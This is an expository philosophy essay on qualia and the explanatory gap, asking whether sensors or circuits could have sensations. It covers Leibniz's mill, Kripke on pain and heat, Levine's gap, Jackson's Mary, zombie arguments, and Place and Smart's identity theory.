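# Qualia and the explanatory gap: whether sensors can supply private sensations, and whether consciousness consists of them

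## What a sensor does, what a sensation is, and the two questions

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as the warmth of a fire on the skin, the look of a ripe tomato or the pitch of a note. They are central to the mind-body problem, the problem of how mental life relates to the body and the brain. Philosophers disagree about whether sensing and processing alone could give something qualia, whether consciousness consists of them, and even what the word means.

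### Heat and warmth

A glass thermometer only registers temperature. When the air heats up, the liquid in the bulb expands and climbs the tube, and anyone who knows the scale can read off the temperature. A thermostat also acts on the temperature it registers. In an older model, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, because one metal expands more than the other, and at a chosen setting the bend opens or closes an electrical contact that controls the boiler. Switching the boiler on or off changes the temperature the thermostat registers next.

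When a person's hand comes too close to the stove, nerve endings in the heated skin fire, signals travel along the arm to the spinal cord and the brain, and the hand pulls back. This description has more parts than the thermostat's, but it also consists of a physical quantity, a signal and a response. The person also feels warmth, and then a burn. This is the only one of the three cases in which people take it for granted that anyone feels anything.

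Life alone may not explain the difference between registering a stimulus and having a sensation. Michael Tye's *Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the many plants that close their leaves at night because changes in temperature and light shift the water in their stems. Tye thinks these inner events have no feel at all or, in the phrase philosophers use, that there is nothing it is like to be a morning glory. His reason, which depends on a contested theory of sensation, is that a plant has no beliefs or desires for the inner events to affect. Still, the example shows that a living thing can register temperature and respond to it in a way that hardly anyone would describe as feeling warmth.

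A colour sensor in a sorting machine produces a voltage that depends on the wavelengths each tomato reflects, and the machine uses that voltage to drop unripe tomatoes into a separate bin. A guitar tuner detects that a string is vibrating 440 times a second and switches on a lamp. A person can sort tomatoes by eye and tune a string by ear, and also experiences the red of the tomato and the pitch of the string.

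The devices can work without registering how a colour looks or what pitch a listener hears because physicists have removed both from their definitions. Byrne, in *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities*, cites Max Planck's remark from the 1920s that physics defines sound by frequency, colour by wavelength, and temperature by an absolute scale based on the second law of thermodynamics, all without reference to what anyone perceives. An engineer could therefore build all the instruments above without knowing what it is like to feel warmth, see red or hear a high note.

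David Chalmers distinguishes between what a mind does and how it feels. *Can Pragmatists Believe in Qualia?* (Champagne, 2016) treats this distinction as central to the debate. People ordinarily want to know only what a thermostat does, but they can ask both questions about the hand at the stove.

Byrne points out that philosophers use "sensation" for two different things. When somebody has a twinge in the left elbow, the word can mean the twinge, which seems to be a disturbance in the elbow, or the experience of the twinge. Colours and temperatures are easy to confuse with experiences in the same way. Redness is, or at least appears to be, a property of the tomato, while what it is like to see the tomato is a property of the experience. The puzzle about sensors is how there can be such experiences, not how there can be heat in a stove.

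### What "qualia" means

In the broad sense, qualia are the qualities people notice when they attend to what their experience is like. Tye's example is seeing a bright turquoise patch in a paint shop, which is very different from seeing a dull brown one. He calls this a difference in phenomenal character, or what it is like for the subject to have the experience. These qualities might be processes in the brain, features that the experience represents the patch as having, or something non-physical. Because the definition doesn't specify which, Tye thinks it is difficult to deny that qualia in this sense exist.

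Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word "quale" into philosophy in 1866. He used it loosely, saying that every day and every week has its own quale. C. I. Lewis gave "qualia" its technical use in *Mind and the World Order* (1929), where it means the recognisable qualities of what experience presents to the mind before the mind interprets it.

Tye then lists three narrower uses of "qualia", each of which adds a piece of theory. One of them ties qualia to sense-data. Many defenders of sense-data came to think of them as inner, non-physical pictures that a person is directly aware of when seeing something. Tye gives the example of a painting of a dalmatian, in which a viewer can attend to the dog or to the blobs of paint on the canvas. On the sense-datum theory, a visual experience likewise has both a subject matter and features that correspond to the blobs, and those features are the qualia.

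Philosophers who reject inner pictures often keep much of this idea. They use "qualia" for intrinsic features of experience that represent nothing. An experience represents something when it presents the world as being a certain way, such as the stove as hot. A feature is intrinsic when a thing has it regardless of its relations to other things, as with an object's mass but not its weight. Such qualia could vary while everything the experience represents stayed the same, and they alone would determine what the experience is like. Tye says this has perhaps become the most common use of the term, and he counts Thomas Nagel, Christopher Peacocke and Ned Block among those who accept such qualities.

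Daniel Dennett uses "qualia" in the most demanding sense, to mean intrinsic properties of experience that are non-physical and ineffable (nobody can put them into words), and that the person who has them cannot be wrong about. He describes qualia in order to deny that they exist.

People could easily talk past one another when "qualia" has these four meanings. Suppose someone who has just touched the stove says that of course there are qualia, because it hurts, and a friend replies that there are none. If the friend means ineffable, non-physical properties, the two may agree about everything that happened. The philosophers' dispute has often looked like this. When asked what qualitative states are, Block borrowed Louis Armstrong's reply to a question about jazz, "If you got to ask, you ain't never gonna get to know". Dennett denied that there were any qualia.

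Philosophers disagree about whether we have qualia, even though qualia are supposed to be obvious. Tim Crane's *The origins of qualia* (2000) finds the same oddity in an earlier dispute about sense-data. G. A. Paul remarked in 1936 that some philosophers could not find any sense-data in their experience, while others could not understand how anyone doubted them. Crane's diagnosis of both disputes is that the disputed term has two senses. In the innocuous sense, having qualia amounts to little more than being conscious. In the demanding sense, saying that we have qualia commits the speaker to a theory. One side affirms that we have qualia in the innocuous sense, while the other denies that we have them in the demanding sense.

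Block, who believes in qualia, makes a related complaint in *Qualia* (1995). He objects that Dennett's definition is what results when an opponent of qualia defines the term. Block allows that qualia might turn out to be physiological states, which Dennett's definition rules out.

Crane adds that sorting out the meanings does not end the argument, because it leaves open whether anything fits the more demanding descriptions. A few philosophers go further than the friend in the kitchen. Tye interprets most illusionists, who hold that experience only seems to have felt qualities, as denying qualia in the broad sense too.

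### Two ways of being private

Dennett's list of the properties that qualia are supposed to have also includes privacy, a word with two meanings. It can mean that only the subject has the sensation. G. E. Moore held something like this about sense-data in his lectures of 1910–11, where he said that no two people can sense the same sense-datum, even when they see the same object. Many things besides sensations are private in this sense. A sneeze belongs only to the person who sneezes, and the bend in a thermostat's metal strip belongs only to that thermostat, although anyone can open the case and see it.

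"Private" can also mean that only the subject can know the sensation, or know what it is like. This is a much stronger claim, and it concerns evidence. An old worry behind it is that a blue violet might give one person the sensation that a yellow marigold gives another, with neither able to tell. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this worry to John Locke in the seventeenth century.

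The bold claim is easy to confuse with a milder one, that people know their own sensations better than anyone else does. Someone can be wrong about whether the crayon on the table is red, but it seems implausible that they could be wrong about having a red sensation. Even if that is right, it does not follow that others cannot know about the sensation too. Block thinks that believers in qualia should accept that people can be mistaken about their own qualia, and that science can investigate qualia.

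Having a sensation does not by itself imply that no one else can know about it. If a machine had a sensation of warmth, the sensation would belong to that machine alone, just as a person's sensation belongs to that person. It would still be an open question whether an engineer with the right instruments could find out about it.

### The question about sensors and the question about consciousness

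The question about sensors is whether registering a temperature, together with whatever a brain or machine then does with the signal, could produce the feeling of warmth, or at least explain it. The question about consciousness is whether being conscious consists only of having sensations such as warmth, colour and pitch.

Answering either question leaves the other open. Someone may be sure that nerve activity produces the sensation of warmth and still think that consciousness includes more than sensations. Galen Strawson, for example, holds that there is an experience of understanding a sentence that is not made up of images and sensory feelings. Tye disagrees. He thinks that without the inner voice, images and emotions that accompany reading, nothing felt would be left. A philosopher could agree with Tye and still believe that no amount of processing will ever account for the felt warmth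 of a stove.

The question about sensors needs a further division, since the doubt that a sensor could supply a sensation may take any of these forms:

- Sensing does not explain sensations.
- Sensing does not guarantee sensations.
- Sensing cannot produce sensations.

The claim about explanation is that a scientist might have a complete account of the nerve endings, the signals and the movement of the hand, and still not understand why all this should feel like warmth, or like anything. Joseph Levine named this difficulty the "explanatory gap" in 1983. Because the gap is in our understanding, the feeling could still be nothing more than the nerve activity.

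The strength of the claim that sensing does not guarantee sensation depends on what counts as "sensing". If sensing is what a thermostat does, hardly anyone will deny that a thing can sense temperature and feel nothing. If it includes everything a human nervous system does with the signal, the claim is that a complete working duplicate of a person might feel nothing, and philosophers disagree sharply about that.

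The claim that sensing cannot produce sensations is stronger still. If it applies to everything, it applies to human beings, whose skin and brain appear to be sensors with a great deal of processing attached, so anyone who holds it has to find another source for the human sensation of warmth. The claim may be only about machines. Tye describes the reaction that silicon is the wrong stuff because consciousness is biological. But that version needs a premise about what nerve tissue has and chips lack, and neither of the weaker claims provides one.

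If sensing could not produce sensations, it would not guarantee them, and if it does not guarantee them, an account of the sensing alone will never show why they had to occur. The reverse inferences fail. Striking a match can produce a flame without guaranteeing one, since the match may be damp. An effect can also be guaranteed but unexplained, as when heating a gas in a sealed vessel always raised its pressure long before anyone could explain why.

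Tye distinguishes these claims in his remarks on robots in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagines a robot that responds to bodily damage through sensors and withdraws from what harms it. It also weighs the harm against other goals, as a hungry person weighs the heat of a plate against the food on it, and it does all this through inner states that interact as a person's do. He says people would have better grounds for thinking that such a robot feels pain than for thinking that it does not. He does not say that the damage sensors alone would settle whether it feels pain.

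How one judges the three claims depends a good deal on what one takes a sensation to be, and there are four common positions. Physicalism, as defined in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, is the claim that all things and all their properties are fundamentally physical, including the warmth a person feels at the stove. The identity theory is the claim that each type of sensation is a type of physical state. The standard example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Functionalism is the view that a sensation is whatever state plays a certain causal role between stimuli, other mental states and behaviour, so a brain and a chip could in principle share it. Dualism is the view that the mental is fundamentally different from the physical, so the feeling of warmth is something more than the events in the skin and the brain.

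## The case that physical accounts leave sensations out

### Leibniz's mill

Philosophers argued that no mechanism could account for the mind long before anyone spoke of an explanatory gap. In *Monadology*, a summary of his metaphysics begun in 1714, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing other parts, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, rather than to a machine.

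Walking among a machine's parts may seem a bad way to find out what it does. A visitor inside an enlarged chess computer would see only switches opening and closing. But with a wiring diagram and the rules of chess, the visitor could work out why those switches produce a particular move, and nothing about how the machine plays would remain to be explained. Leibniz has to claim that no diagram would explain perception in the same way. He did think that looking more closely would not help. *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* quotes a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, in which Leibniz wrote that even eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies would bring us no closer to the origin of perception.

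Leibniz used "perception" for any state in which one thing represents many, not for a felt quality. He distinguished perception from consciousness, and held that a person in a faint or a dreamless sleep still has perceptions. His mill argument is therefore a precursor of the modern arguments about warmth and colour, but isn't quite one of them.

Historians also disagree about why Leibniz thought perception inexplicable. Stewart Duncan thinks he was relying on the reader's sense that no explanation could be given, which would bring him close to the modern idea of an explanatory gap. *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* favours a different reading of the *Monadology*, in which matter cannot explain perception because matter always has parts, while a perception brings many things together in something undivided. In other writings Leibniz argued that matter is passive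 while perceiving is an activity. If Duncan is right, the argument has a weakness that Leibniz himself raised with Bayle. He said that failing to conceive of something does not prove it impossible when the difficulty lies only in our imagination.

Even if perception has no mechanical explanation, concluding that machines do not perceive requires a further principle. Leibniz's principle was that a body can have only the properties that follow from its nature. Most of his opponents would have agreed, although John Locke allowed that God might have added the power of thought to matter. Anyone who rejects the principle can agree that a visitor to Leibniz's mill would find nothing that explains perception, and still believe that the machine perceives.

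### Pain and heat

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, gave a different argument against the identity theory, especially the claim that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres. Identity theorists had compared this claim with the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules, but Kripke argued that the comparison fails.

Kripke calls a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because Franklin might never have invented them. So the statement that Franklin was the inventor of bifocals is true but could have been false. If an identity statement with a rigid designator on each side is true, it could not have been false, because there is no possible situation in which the two terms pick out different things.

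Kripke takes "heat", "molecular motion", "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" all to be rigid. (Another brain state would serve as well as C-fibre stimulation.) So if heat is molecular motion, there could not have been heat without molecular motion. Likewise, if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could have occurred without the other. Yet both identities seem as if they could have been false, and anyone who accepts them has to explain why they seem that way.

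Kripke can explain why heat and molecular motion seem separable. People identify heat by the sensation it gives them. When they think they are imagining heat that isn't molecular motion, they are really imagining something else that gives people the same sensation. They can also imagine a planet whose inhabitants feel no warmth when molecules move fast, but a fire there would still be hot. Both situations are possible, and heat is still molecular motion in both.

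This explanation does not carry over to pain. A person feels a fire's heat through a sensation of warmth, and the heat and the sensation can each occur without the other. Pain is not felt through a separate sensation, and anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. Someone who imagines hurting with no C-fibres firing therefore cannot have mistaken something else for pain.

Kripke also makes the argument by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, and the earth will be hot even if nobody is there to feel it. Making creatures that feel this motion as warmth is a separate task. To create C-fibre stimulation, God only has to make creatures with C-fibres and stimulate them. It seems God would then have to do something more to make them feel the stimulation as pain, rather than as a tickle, as warmth, or as nothing. But if pain were simply C-fibre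 stimulation, creating the stimulation would already have created the pain.

Some identity theorists reply that a brain state counts as pain because of what it does, such as responding to pinpricks and causing winces, and that the same brain state could have existed without doing those things. The brain state would then only happen to be a pain, just as Franklin only happened to invent bifocals. Kripke finds this absurd because it implies that the very pain someone has now could have existed without being a pain, or even a mental state at all.

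He concludes that the identity theorist may still have other replies, but he thinks the failure of the comparison with heat counts heavily against the usual forms of materialism (an older word for physicalism).

### From impossible to unexplained

Levine thought Kripke had noticed something important but drawn too strong a conclusion from it. What we can imagine depends on what we know and understand, so an identity that seems open to doubt may still hold necessarily. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) therefore set out to turn Kripke's argument about what pain is into an argument about what we can explain.

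Levine asks what people learn when they learn that heat is the motion of molecules. Before the discovery, they knew heat as whatever they feel as warmth, makes the mercury in a thermometer expand and causes some gases to rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do these things. In his view, the ordinary notion of heat consisted entirely of this causal role, so understanding how molecules play it leaves nothing more to explain.

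The discovery that pain is the firing of C-fibres would also explain how pain warns of damage. A sharp piece of metal breaks the skin and excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which set off the movements that pull the hand away. But the ordinary notion of pain includes how it feels as well as what it does, and Levine can find nothing about C-fibre firing that suits it to the feel of pain better than to some other feel. So the identity could be true without explaining why pain feels the way it does.

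Levine thinks the point is easier to see with colour. Let R be the full physical story of what happens when someone sees a ripe McIntosh apple, including the wavelengths that reach the retina and the receptors and processors that distinguish them. Let G be the corresponding story for a ripe cucumber. The differences between R and G explain how a person can sort apples from cucumbers, but they do not seem to explain why the experience that goes with R is the red one. Levine says we can just as easily imagine G underlying the experience that people in fact have when they look at the apple.

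Levine accepts that molecular motion does not explain why heat feels warm. But that feeling belongs to the person by the fire, so objecting that heat has the same problem only raises the question about sensations again. Physicists could explain heat without explaining the feeling, but an account of sensations has to include it.

### Functional definitions and brute facts

Functionalists can accept that pain is imaginable without C-fibres, since they think other physical states could play its causal role. Levine thinks they still face the explanatory gap. Even if psychologists could describe the complete causal role of pain, we could still ask why being in the state that plays it feels the way pain does. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China organised to play this role, and it is at least doubtful that the nation would be in pain.

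Partly in response to cases like Block's, some functionalists had adopted a mixed view, on which a creature is conscious because it has the right organisation, but what its experiences are like depends on the physical states that implement that organisation. Levine replies that this brings back the question of why C-fibre firing should feel the way it does, which neither the functional definition nor the physical state explains.

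Whether physical accounts leave sensations out depends largely on what counts as an explanation. On one well-known model, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. If "pain is C-fibre firing" is true, someone could use it as a premise to deduce that a particular person is in pain, so on that model there would be no gap. Levine also wants an explanation to make it intelligible why the event happens, though he concedes that he has no theory of intelligibility.

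He then raises an awkward comparison with gravity. The law of gravity explains why bodies fall and seems to leave nothing out. Yet the strength of gravity depends on a constant whose value, as far as he has been told, physicists do not derive from anything more basic. He does not feel owed an explanation of that value, and he asks why the link between a brain state and a feeling should be different.

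Levine answers that consciousness occurs only in large and highly organised physical systems. A physicalist can expect some unexplained facts at the most basic level of physics. It would be odd to find more of them at the level of animals and their nervous systems, because physicalism as Levine understands it implies that an underlying physical mechanism can explain whatever happens there. This expectation is reasonable, but it comes from physicalism. Someone who already doubts physicalism may see no need to assume that the feel of pain has an explanation, and may accept it as one more basic fact, as physicists accept the constant.

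Levine finds a forerunner in Locke, who thought that the tiny particles striking our senses have no intelligible connection with the simple ideas they cause, such as our ideas of colours. Locke held that God attached each idea to its particles and could have attached them differently. As long as the connection looks arbitrary, Levine says, people will be able to imagine one side without the other. He uses this to explain the difference that Kripke noticed between pain and heat. We can imagine C-fibre firing without pain because nothing we know about C-fibres shows why their firing should hurt. But once we describe the case properly, we cannot imagine the molecular motion without heat, because the motion explains everything there is to explain about heat.

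### C-fibres or D-valves

If Levine is right, there is a practical problem. Suppose that pain is some physical state, and that C-fibres fire whenever a human is in pain. Aliens arrive who wince, complain and nurse their injuries as we do, and whose inner states interact as ours do. Their nervous system is hydraulic, an idea Levine takes from David Lewis, and where C-fibres would fire in us, they have valves that open, which Levine calls D-valves.

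If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the aliens, who have D-valves instead, don't feel what we feel. But if pain is the broader physical state of having either firing C-fibres or open D-valves, they do. We can't find out which is true by studying humans, because humans in pain have firing C-fibres either way. Nor can we find out from the aliens' behaviour, which would also be the same either way. Levine concludes that even if some identity between a feeling and a physical state is true, we cannot find out which one. The same problem arises if we identify feelings with functional states, because we would need to know how similar a creature's organisation must be to ours for it to feel what we feel.

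If some property of C-fibre firing explained why the firing hurts, we could settle whether the opening of D-valves also hurts by checking whether it has that property.

Sydney Shoemaker suggested that the broader, either-or state is a poor candidate for pain, because in humans the firing of C-fibres explains everything that pain causes and the valves contribute nothing. Levine answers that this assumes the point in dispute, that whatever explains the effects of pain also explains how it feels.

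Consciousness researchers face a version of the same difficulty. McKilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* distinguishes two worries. One is that consciousness might still seem mysterious after we have a scientific theory of it. The other is that our limited access to consciousness makes it hard to choose between rival theories. Philosophers have written much more about the first. Levine's C-fibres and D-valves are an early and extreme example of the second, since he thinks no possible evidence would help us choose.

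### Where Levine ended up

Levine wrote in 1983 that his version of the argument was weaker than Kripke's because it did not conclude that physicalism is false. He thought it was still a problem for physicalists. The only response he could see for them was to deny or dissolve the intuition that something is missing, and he thought this would take them closer to denying qualia than most of them wanted.

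Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* recounts Levine's argument for remaining a physicalist. Pain makes people pull their hands away from stoves. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then pain must be physical too, or else every such movement has two complete causes. Levine therefore thought there were excellent reasons to believe that consciousness is physical, but also to doubt that any physical description captures it. In *The Explanatory Gap*, Levine (2009) was still outlining how a physicalist might accept the gap.

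By 2018 Levine was treating the gap as a positive argument against physicalism, according to a review of his collection *Quality and Content* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, which quotes him as having "come closer to Chalmers". He and David Chalmers still differed over the argument's strength. Chalmers offers a proof, while Levine offers an inference to the best explanation, which more evidence could overturn. According to Closer To Truth, Levine went further in 2019, saying that he strongly inclined towards strong emergentism, the view that conscious states are something over and above physical states and arise from them under basic laws of nature. In 1983, when he compared pain with gravity, he had found it odd that there should be basic facts at the level of whole nervous systems, but the laws he later leaned towards are facts of that kind.

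### Mary

In 1982, the year before Levine's paper, Frank Jackson published the best-known argument that physical facts leave something out. In his story, Mary is a brilliant scientist whose captors have kept her since birth in a black and white room. She studies colour from black and white books and screens until she knows every physical fact about colours and colour vision. When they let her out, she sees a red rose and says, "So, that is what it is like to experience red." Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a real-life parallel in Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who could not see colours.

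The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. On her release, she learns a fact about seeing red that she did not know before.
3. So there is a fact about seeing red that is not a physical fact.

Before she saw red, Mary knew about wavelengths and nerve cells, and also what causes experiences of red, what they cause, and how they resemble and differ from other colour experiences. If she still had something to learn, she had not learned what the experience is like from a description of what it does. The argument therefore challenges functionalism as well as identity theory.

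David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow rejected the second premise. They agreed that Mary gains something, but said that she gains abilities rather than facts. She can now recognise red things by looking, imagine a red expanse and remember seeing red. Similarly, someone who has read every book about bicycles and then learns to ride one gains a skill but learns no new fact about bicycles. They thought that knowing what it is like to see red is this kind of know-how.

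Tye thinks this reply is stronger than its critics suppose, but he objects that people can see many more shades than they can remember. Suppose the rose is a specific shade, red-17. While Mary looks at it, she knows what it is like to see that shade. If she is shown red-17 and the very similar red-18 a moment later, she cannot reliably tell which one matches the rose. She can't imagine red-17 as opposed to red-18, and she can't remember it precisely enough to recognise it. So she knew what it was like to see red-17 without having any of the abilities on the list.

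Lewis and Nemirow could add another ability, such as attending to the shade while it is in view. But it is hard to describe that ability without mentioning that Mary is aware of what the shade is like, which is the knowledge they wanted to explain. The objection suggests that Mary learns more than how to recognise, imagine and remember, though it does not prove that she learns a non-physical fact.

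Other physicalists accept that Mary makes a discovery, but say that she gains a phenomenal concept, a new way of thinking about a physical fact she already knew. Daniel Dennett denies that a Mary who truly knew everything would be surprised, and uses a story about a robot, RoboMary, to make this easier to believe.

Some philosophers say that Mary lacked acquaintance, the direct awareness of an experience that comes with having it. *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* counts most dualists and some physicalists among them. It reports Chalmers's objection that these physicalists will need to explain acquaintance and will not be able to do so in physical terms. If he is right, their account still leaves an explanatory gap, now between the physical facts and acquaintance. Levine came to a similar view, which helped draw him away from physicalism.

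Jackson, the most famous defender of the second premise, later rejected the argument's conclusion. The Montreal Review's *Brian McLaughlin On the Problem of Consciousness* describes him as a former champion of qualia who now holds that experience simply represents the external world, and that people have no direct acquaintance with their experiences. On that view, Mary's first sight of the rose doesn't introduce her to an inner quality that her books left out. Jackson's change of mind doesn't refute the argument, whose strength still depends on its premises.

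### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person but has no experience. Tye imagines himself lying on a beach with a glass of wine, watching the waves. His zombie twin has the same brain states, sips at the same moments and makes the same remarks about the view, but does not experience the sight of the waves or the taste of the wine. People who use the example claim only that zombies are possible in the widest sense, as a world with different laws of nature might be. Hardly any of them believe that zombies exist, or even that the actual laws of nature allow them.

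Chalmers sets out the argument step by step in *Joe Levine’s Purple Haze*, a commentary on Levine's 2001 book. Let P be the complete truth about the world's microphysics, and let Q be some truth about experience, for example that someone feels warm. The argument runs:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
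4. So materialism is false.

The third step is fairly safe. Physicalists disagree about whether a feeling is identical with a brain state, but they all believe that the physical facts determine the rest. On their view, a world that matched ours particle for particle must have the same mountains, lakes and toothaches. If such a world could lack the toothaches, the physical facts do not determine everything. The argument therefore applies even to physicalists whom Kripke's argument about identity might not affect.

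Chalmers calls those who reject the first step type-A materialists. They say that zombies only seem conceivable, just as people can think they are conceiving of a largest prime number until they see the proof that there isn't one. To avoid relying on such mistakes, Chalmers restricts the premise to what would still be conceivable after ideal reflection. A type-A materialist then has to identify the hidden contradiction in the idea of a zombie. One way is to define experience by its causal role, so that a creature with the same inner workings as a person must have the same experiences. To someone who finds Mary's case or Levine's red and green case compelling, that definition will seem to describe something other than experience.

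Type-B materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Brian Loar took this position in 1990. Michael Tye illustrates it with his own name. He can suppose without contradiction that he isn't Michael Tye, since he could be an impostor or have been misinformed about his past. But if he is Michael Tye, there is no possible world in which he is someone else. So what is conceivable may be impossible, and the step from conceivability to possibility needs a defence.

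The comparison with water tests that defence. Levine says that a world with all our physics but no water can be described without contradiction, and so can a zombie world. The two differ once we add the identities that leave nothing unexplained. "Water is H2O" is one of these, and it rules out the waterless world. None of them rules out the zombie world, because only an identity between a feeling and a brain state would do that, and such an identity leaves something unexplained.

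Chalmers objects that people can positively imagine zombies, but nobody can imagine a world with every molecule of our lakes and rivers in place and no water in it. If he is right, we cannot use the water case to show that imagination misleads us about zombies. Someone who says that zombies are imaginable but impossible then needs a special reason to distrust imagination in this one case, and Chalmers complains that Levine never gave one.

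Levine replied to the demand for a proof, though not to the complaint. He argued that no further fact is needed to make water necessarily H2O, because water is H2O and everything is necessarily itself. If a feeling is a brain state, it is necessarily that brain state for the same reason, whatever people can imagine. Closer To Truth adds that he considered the link between what is coherent and what is possible a substantive claim, which Chalmers had assumed without showing it.

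This leaves the second step unproved but not plainly false, since on most subjects what we can coherently describe is our best evidence of what is possible. But a physicalist who accepts that feelings are brain states has a consistent position, which the argument refutes only if one already trusts imagination on this subject. The physicalist must then accept an identity that would look arbitrary even to someone who knew all the physics. This apparent arbitrariness is Levine's gap, which a physicalist can admit without giving up physicalism.

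### Neurons and circuits

Apart from the mill, these arguments are about people. Kripke's example is human pain, Levine's colour case begins in the retina, and Mary is an expert on human vision. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) defines the hard problem as the question of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience.

An engineer can explain how the tomato-sorting machine uses its colour sensor, but the explanation doesn't show why any tomato should look red to anyone. Levine found the same gap in the account of the retina and the brain. The gap doesn't show that circuits cannot produce sensations, because the same reasoning would apply to nerve cells, which do produce sensations such as warmth in people.

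Leibniz accepted the conclusion for both brains and machines. In a draft letter to Queen Sophie Charlotte in 1702, quoted in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, he wrote that no traces or motions in the brain would reveal the source of perception, any more than the wheels of a watch would. He could say this because he attributed perception to simple substances. The explanatory gap applies to brains too, so it cannot support the conclusion for machines alone.

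If the zombie argument is sound, it establishes more than an explanatory gap. A complete physical description, even of a living human body, would not guarantee a sensation. But those who believe that zombies are possible in the widest sense can still hold, as Levine does in his later work, that the actual laws of nature rule them out. Given those laws, a brain in the right state always comes with a feeling.

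What a machine could feel would then depend on what the laws connect with feelings. If they connect feelings with living cells, no circuit would feel warmth. They might instead connect feelings with organisation, so that anything whose parts interacted as a brain's parts do would feel what the brain's owner feels. A dualist such as Chalmers can accept laws of this second kind, and so accept that a suitably organised machine has qualia, while still holding the zombie argument, which favours neither kind of law. Philosophers need other considerations to choose between them, such as what would happen to a person's experiences if surgeons replaced the neurons with chips one at a time.

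A physicalist is in much the same position. Suppose engineers build an artificial hand with heat sensors and a controller that works just as a human nervous system does. When the hand touches a hot stove, the machine feels warmth if that feeling is a state that nerve cells and circuits can share, but not if only nerve cells can be in it. If Levine is right about the aliens with D-valves, the engineers, like the people who met those aliens, cannot show whether the machine feels warm.

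## Identity theory: sensations are physical states of the brain

### Clouds, lightning and a green after-image

When U. T. Place wrote about consciousness in the 1950s, most physicalists were behaviourists. They might say that an itch is a passing tendency to scratch. Place accepted this kind of account for knowing, believing and intending, but thought that sensations and mental images also required some inner process. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), he argued that people can accept inner processes without becoming dualists, because those processes may be in the brain.

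The standard objection was that words for sensations and words for brain processes mean different things. People can describe their pains without knowing anything about their brains, and there is no contradiction in saying that a man is in pain while nothing is going on in his brain. Place agreed that the meanings differ, but denied that this showed sensations weren't brain processes. Some statements, such as "a square is an equilateral rectangle", are true by definition. Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" might instead be true in the way that "his table is an old packing case" is. The table and the packing case are the same object, but someone has to look at the table to find that out.

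The table is a single case, so Place also wanted a general example, and he used the fact that a cloud is a mass of water droplets. "Cloud" and "mass of droplets" differ in meaning, since clouds in fairy tales are solid enough to hold people up. But a climber who walks into a cloud can watch the white mass turn into mist, whereas nobody can see nerve cells by attending more closely to a pain. Place therefore preferred the comparison with lightning, which is a motion of electric charges even though nobody can see the charges by watching a flash carefully.

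Place argues that physicists can say lightning is the motion of charges, rather than something that accompanies it, because that motion directly explains what people observe. It stimulates their eyes in a way that leads them to report a flash. Regular correlation isn't enough, since the tides follow the phases of the moon but are not the moon. The moon affects the person who measures the tide only indirectly, by moving the water. By this test, consciousness is a brain process if processes in the brain explain what people report about their experiences.

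The physiologist Charles Sherrington thought science could not explain how brain activity leads to seeing. He could trace sunlight into the eye and on to the electrical disturbance in the cortex, but nothing in that chain explained why a person then sees a bright disc in the sky. Place thought Sherrington had committed the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of treating a description of how things look as a description of objects on an inner screen.

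Suppose someone stares at a red lamp, looks away at a white wall and reports a green after-image, though nothing on the wall or in the brain has turned green. According to Place, the person means only that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a green patch of light. People learn to describe the things around them first, and only later use the same words for their experiences. If the report described a green object instead, that object would have to be outside the physical world. On Place's account, the physiologist has to show that the after-image involves the sort of brain process that green light normally causes.

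This removes the need for a green object, but it doesn't answer Levine's question of why a brain process should go with one experience rather than another. Levine can ask this without supposing that anything in the head is green. Place's test requires an explanation of what people report, and such an explanation may leave Levine's question open.

### Smart's orange after-image

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) defended Place's thesis against eight objections. His main motive was simplicity. Science seemed to be showing that organisms are physical and chemical mechanisms, and he couldn't believe that sensations were the one exception. If they were, basic laws would have to connect sensations with arrangements of billions of neurons, but he expected basic laws to concern simple things such as particles. He admitted that this was largely "a confession of faith".

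Smart was most worried by an objection that he thought came from the philosopher Max Black. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are the same planet, but people identify it by two different properties, its appearance in the morning and in the evening. If a sensation is a brain process, people must likewise identify it by some property when they introspect. That property seems to be how the sensation feels, which no physiology book mentions. So even if there is only one process, it seems to have a non-physical property.

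Smart replied with an account of what people mean when they report a sensation. His example is an after-image that is yellowish towards its edge and orange towards its centre. In his view, reporting it means roughly that something is going on in him which is like what goes on when he is awake, his eyes are open and there is an orange in front of him in good light. Someone who reports this is making a comparison, without saying what is going on or what features it has.

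Smart calls the words of such a report topic-neutral, because they leave open whether the process is physical. In the same way, "someone is in the room" can be true because the doctor is in the room, even if the speaker has never heard of doctors. Aristotle believed the brain cooled the body, but he could still report his after-images correctly, and in doing so he may have been reporting brain processes.

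Smart also answers the objection that a surgeon would find nothing orange in the brain. He identifies the brain process with the experience of having an orange after-image, and that experience isn't orange.

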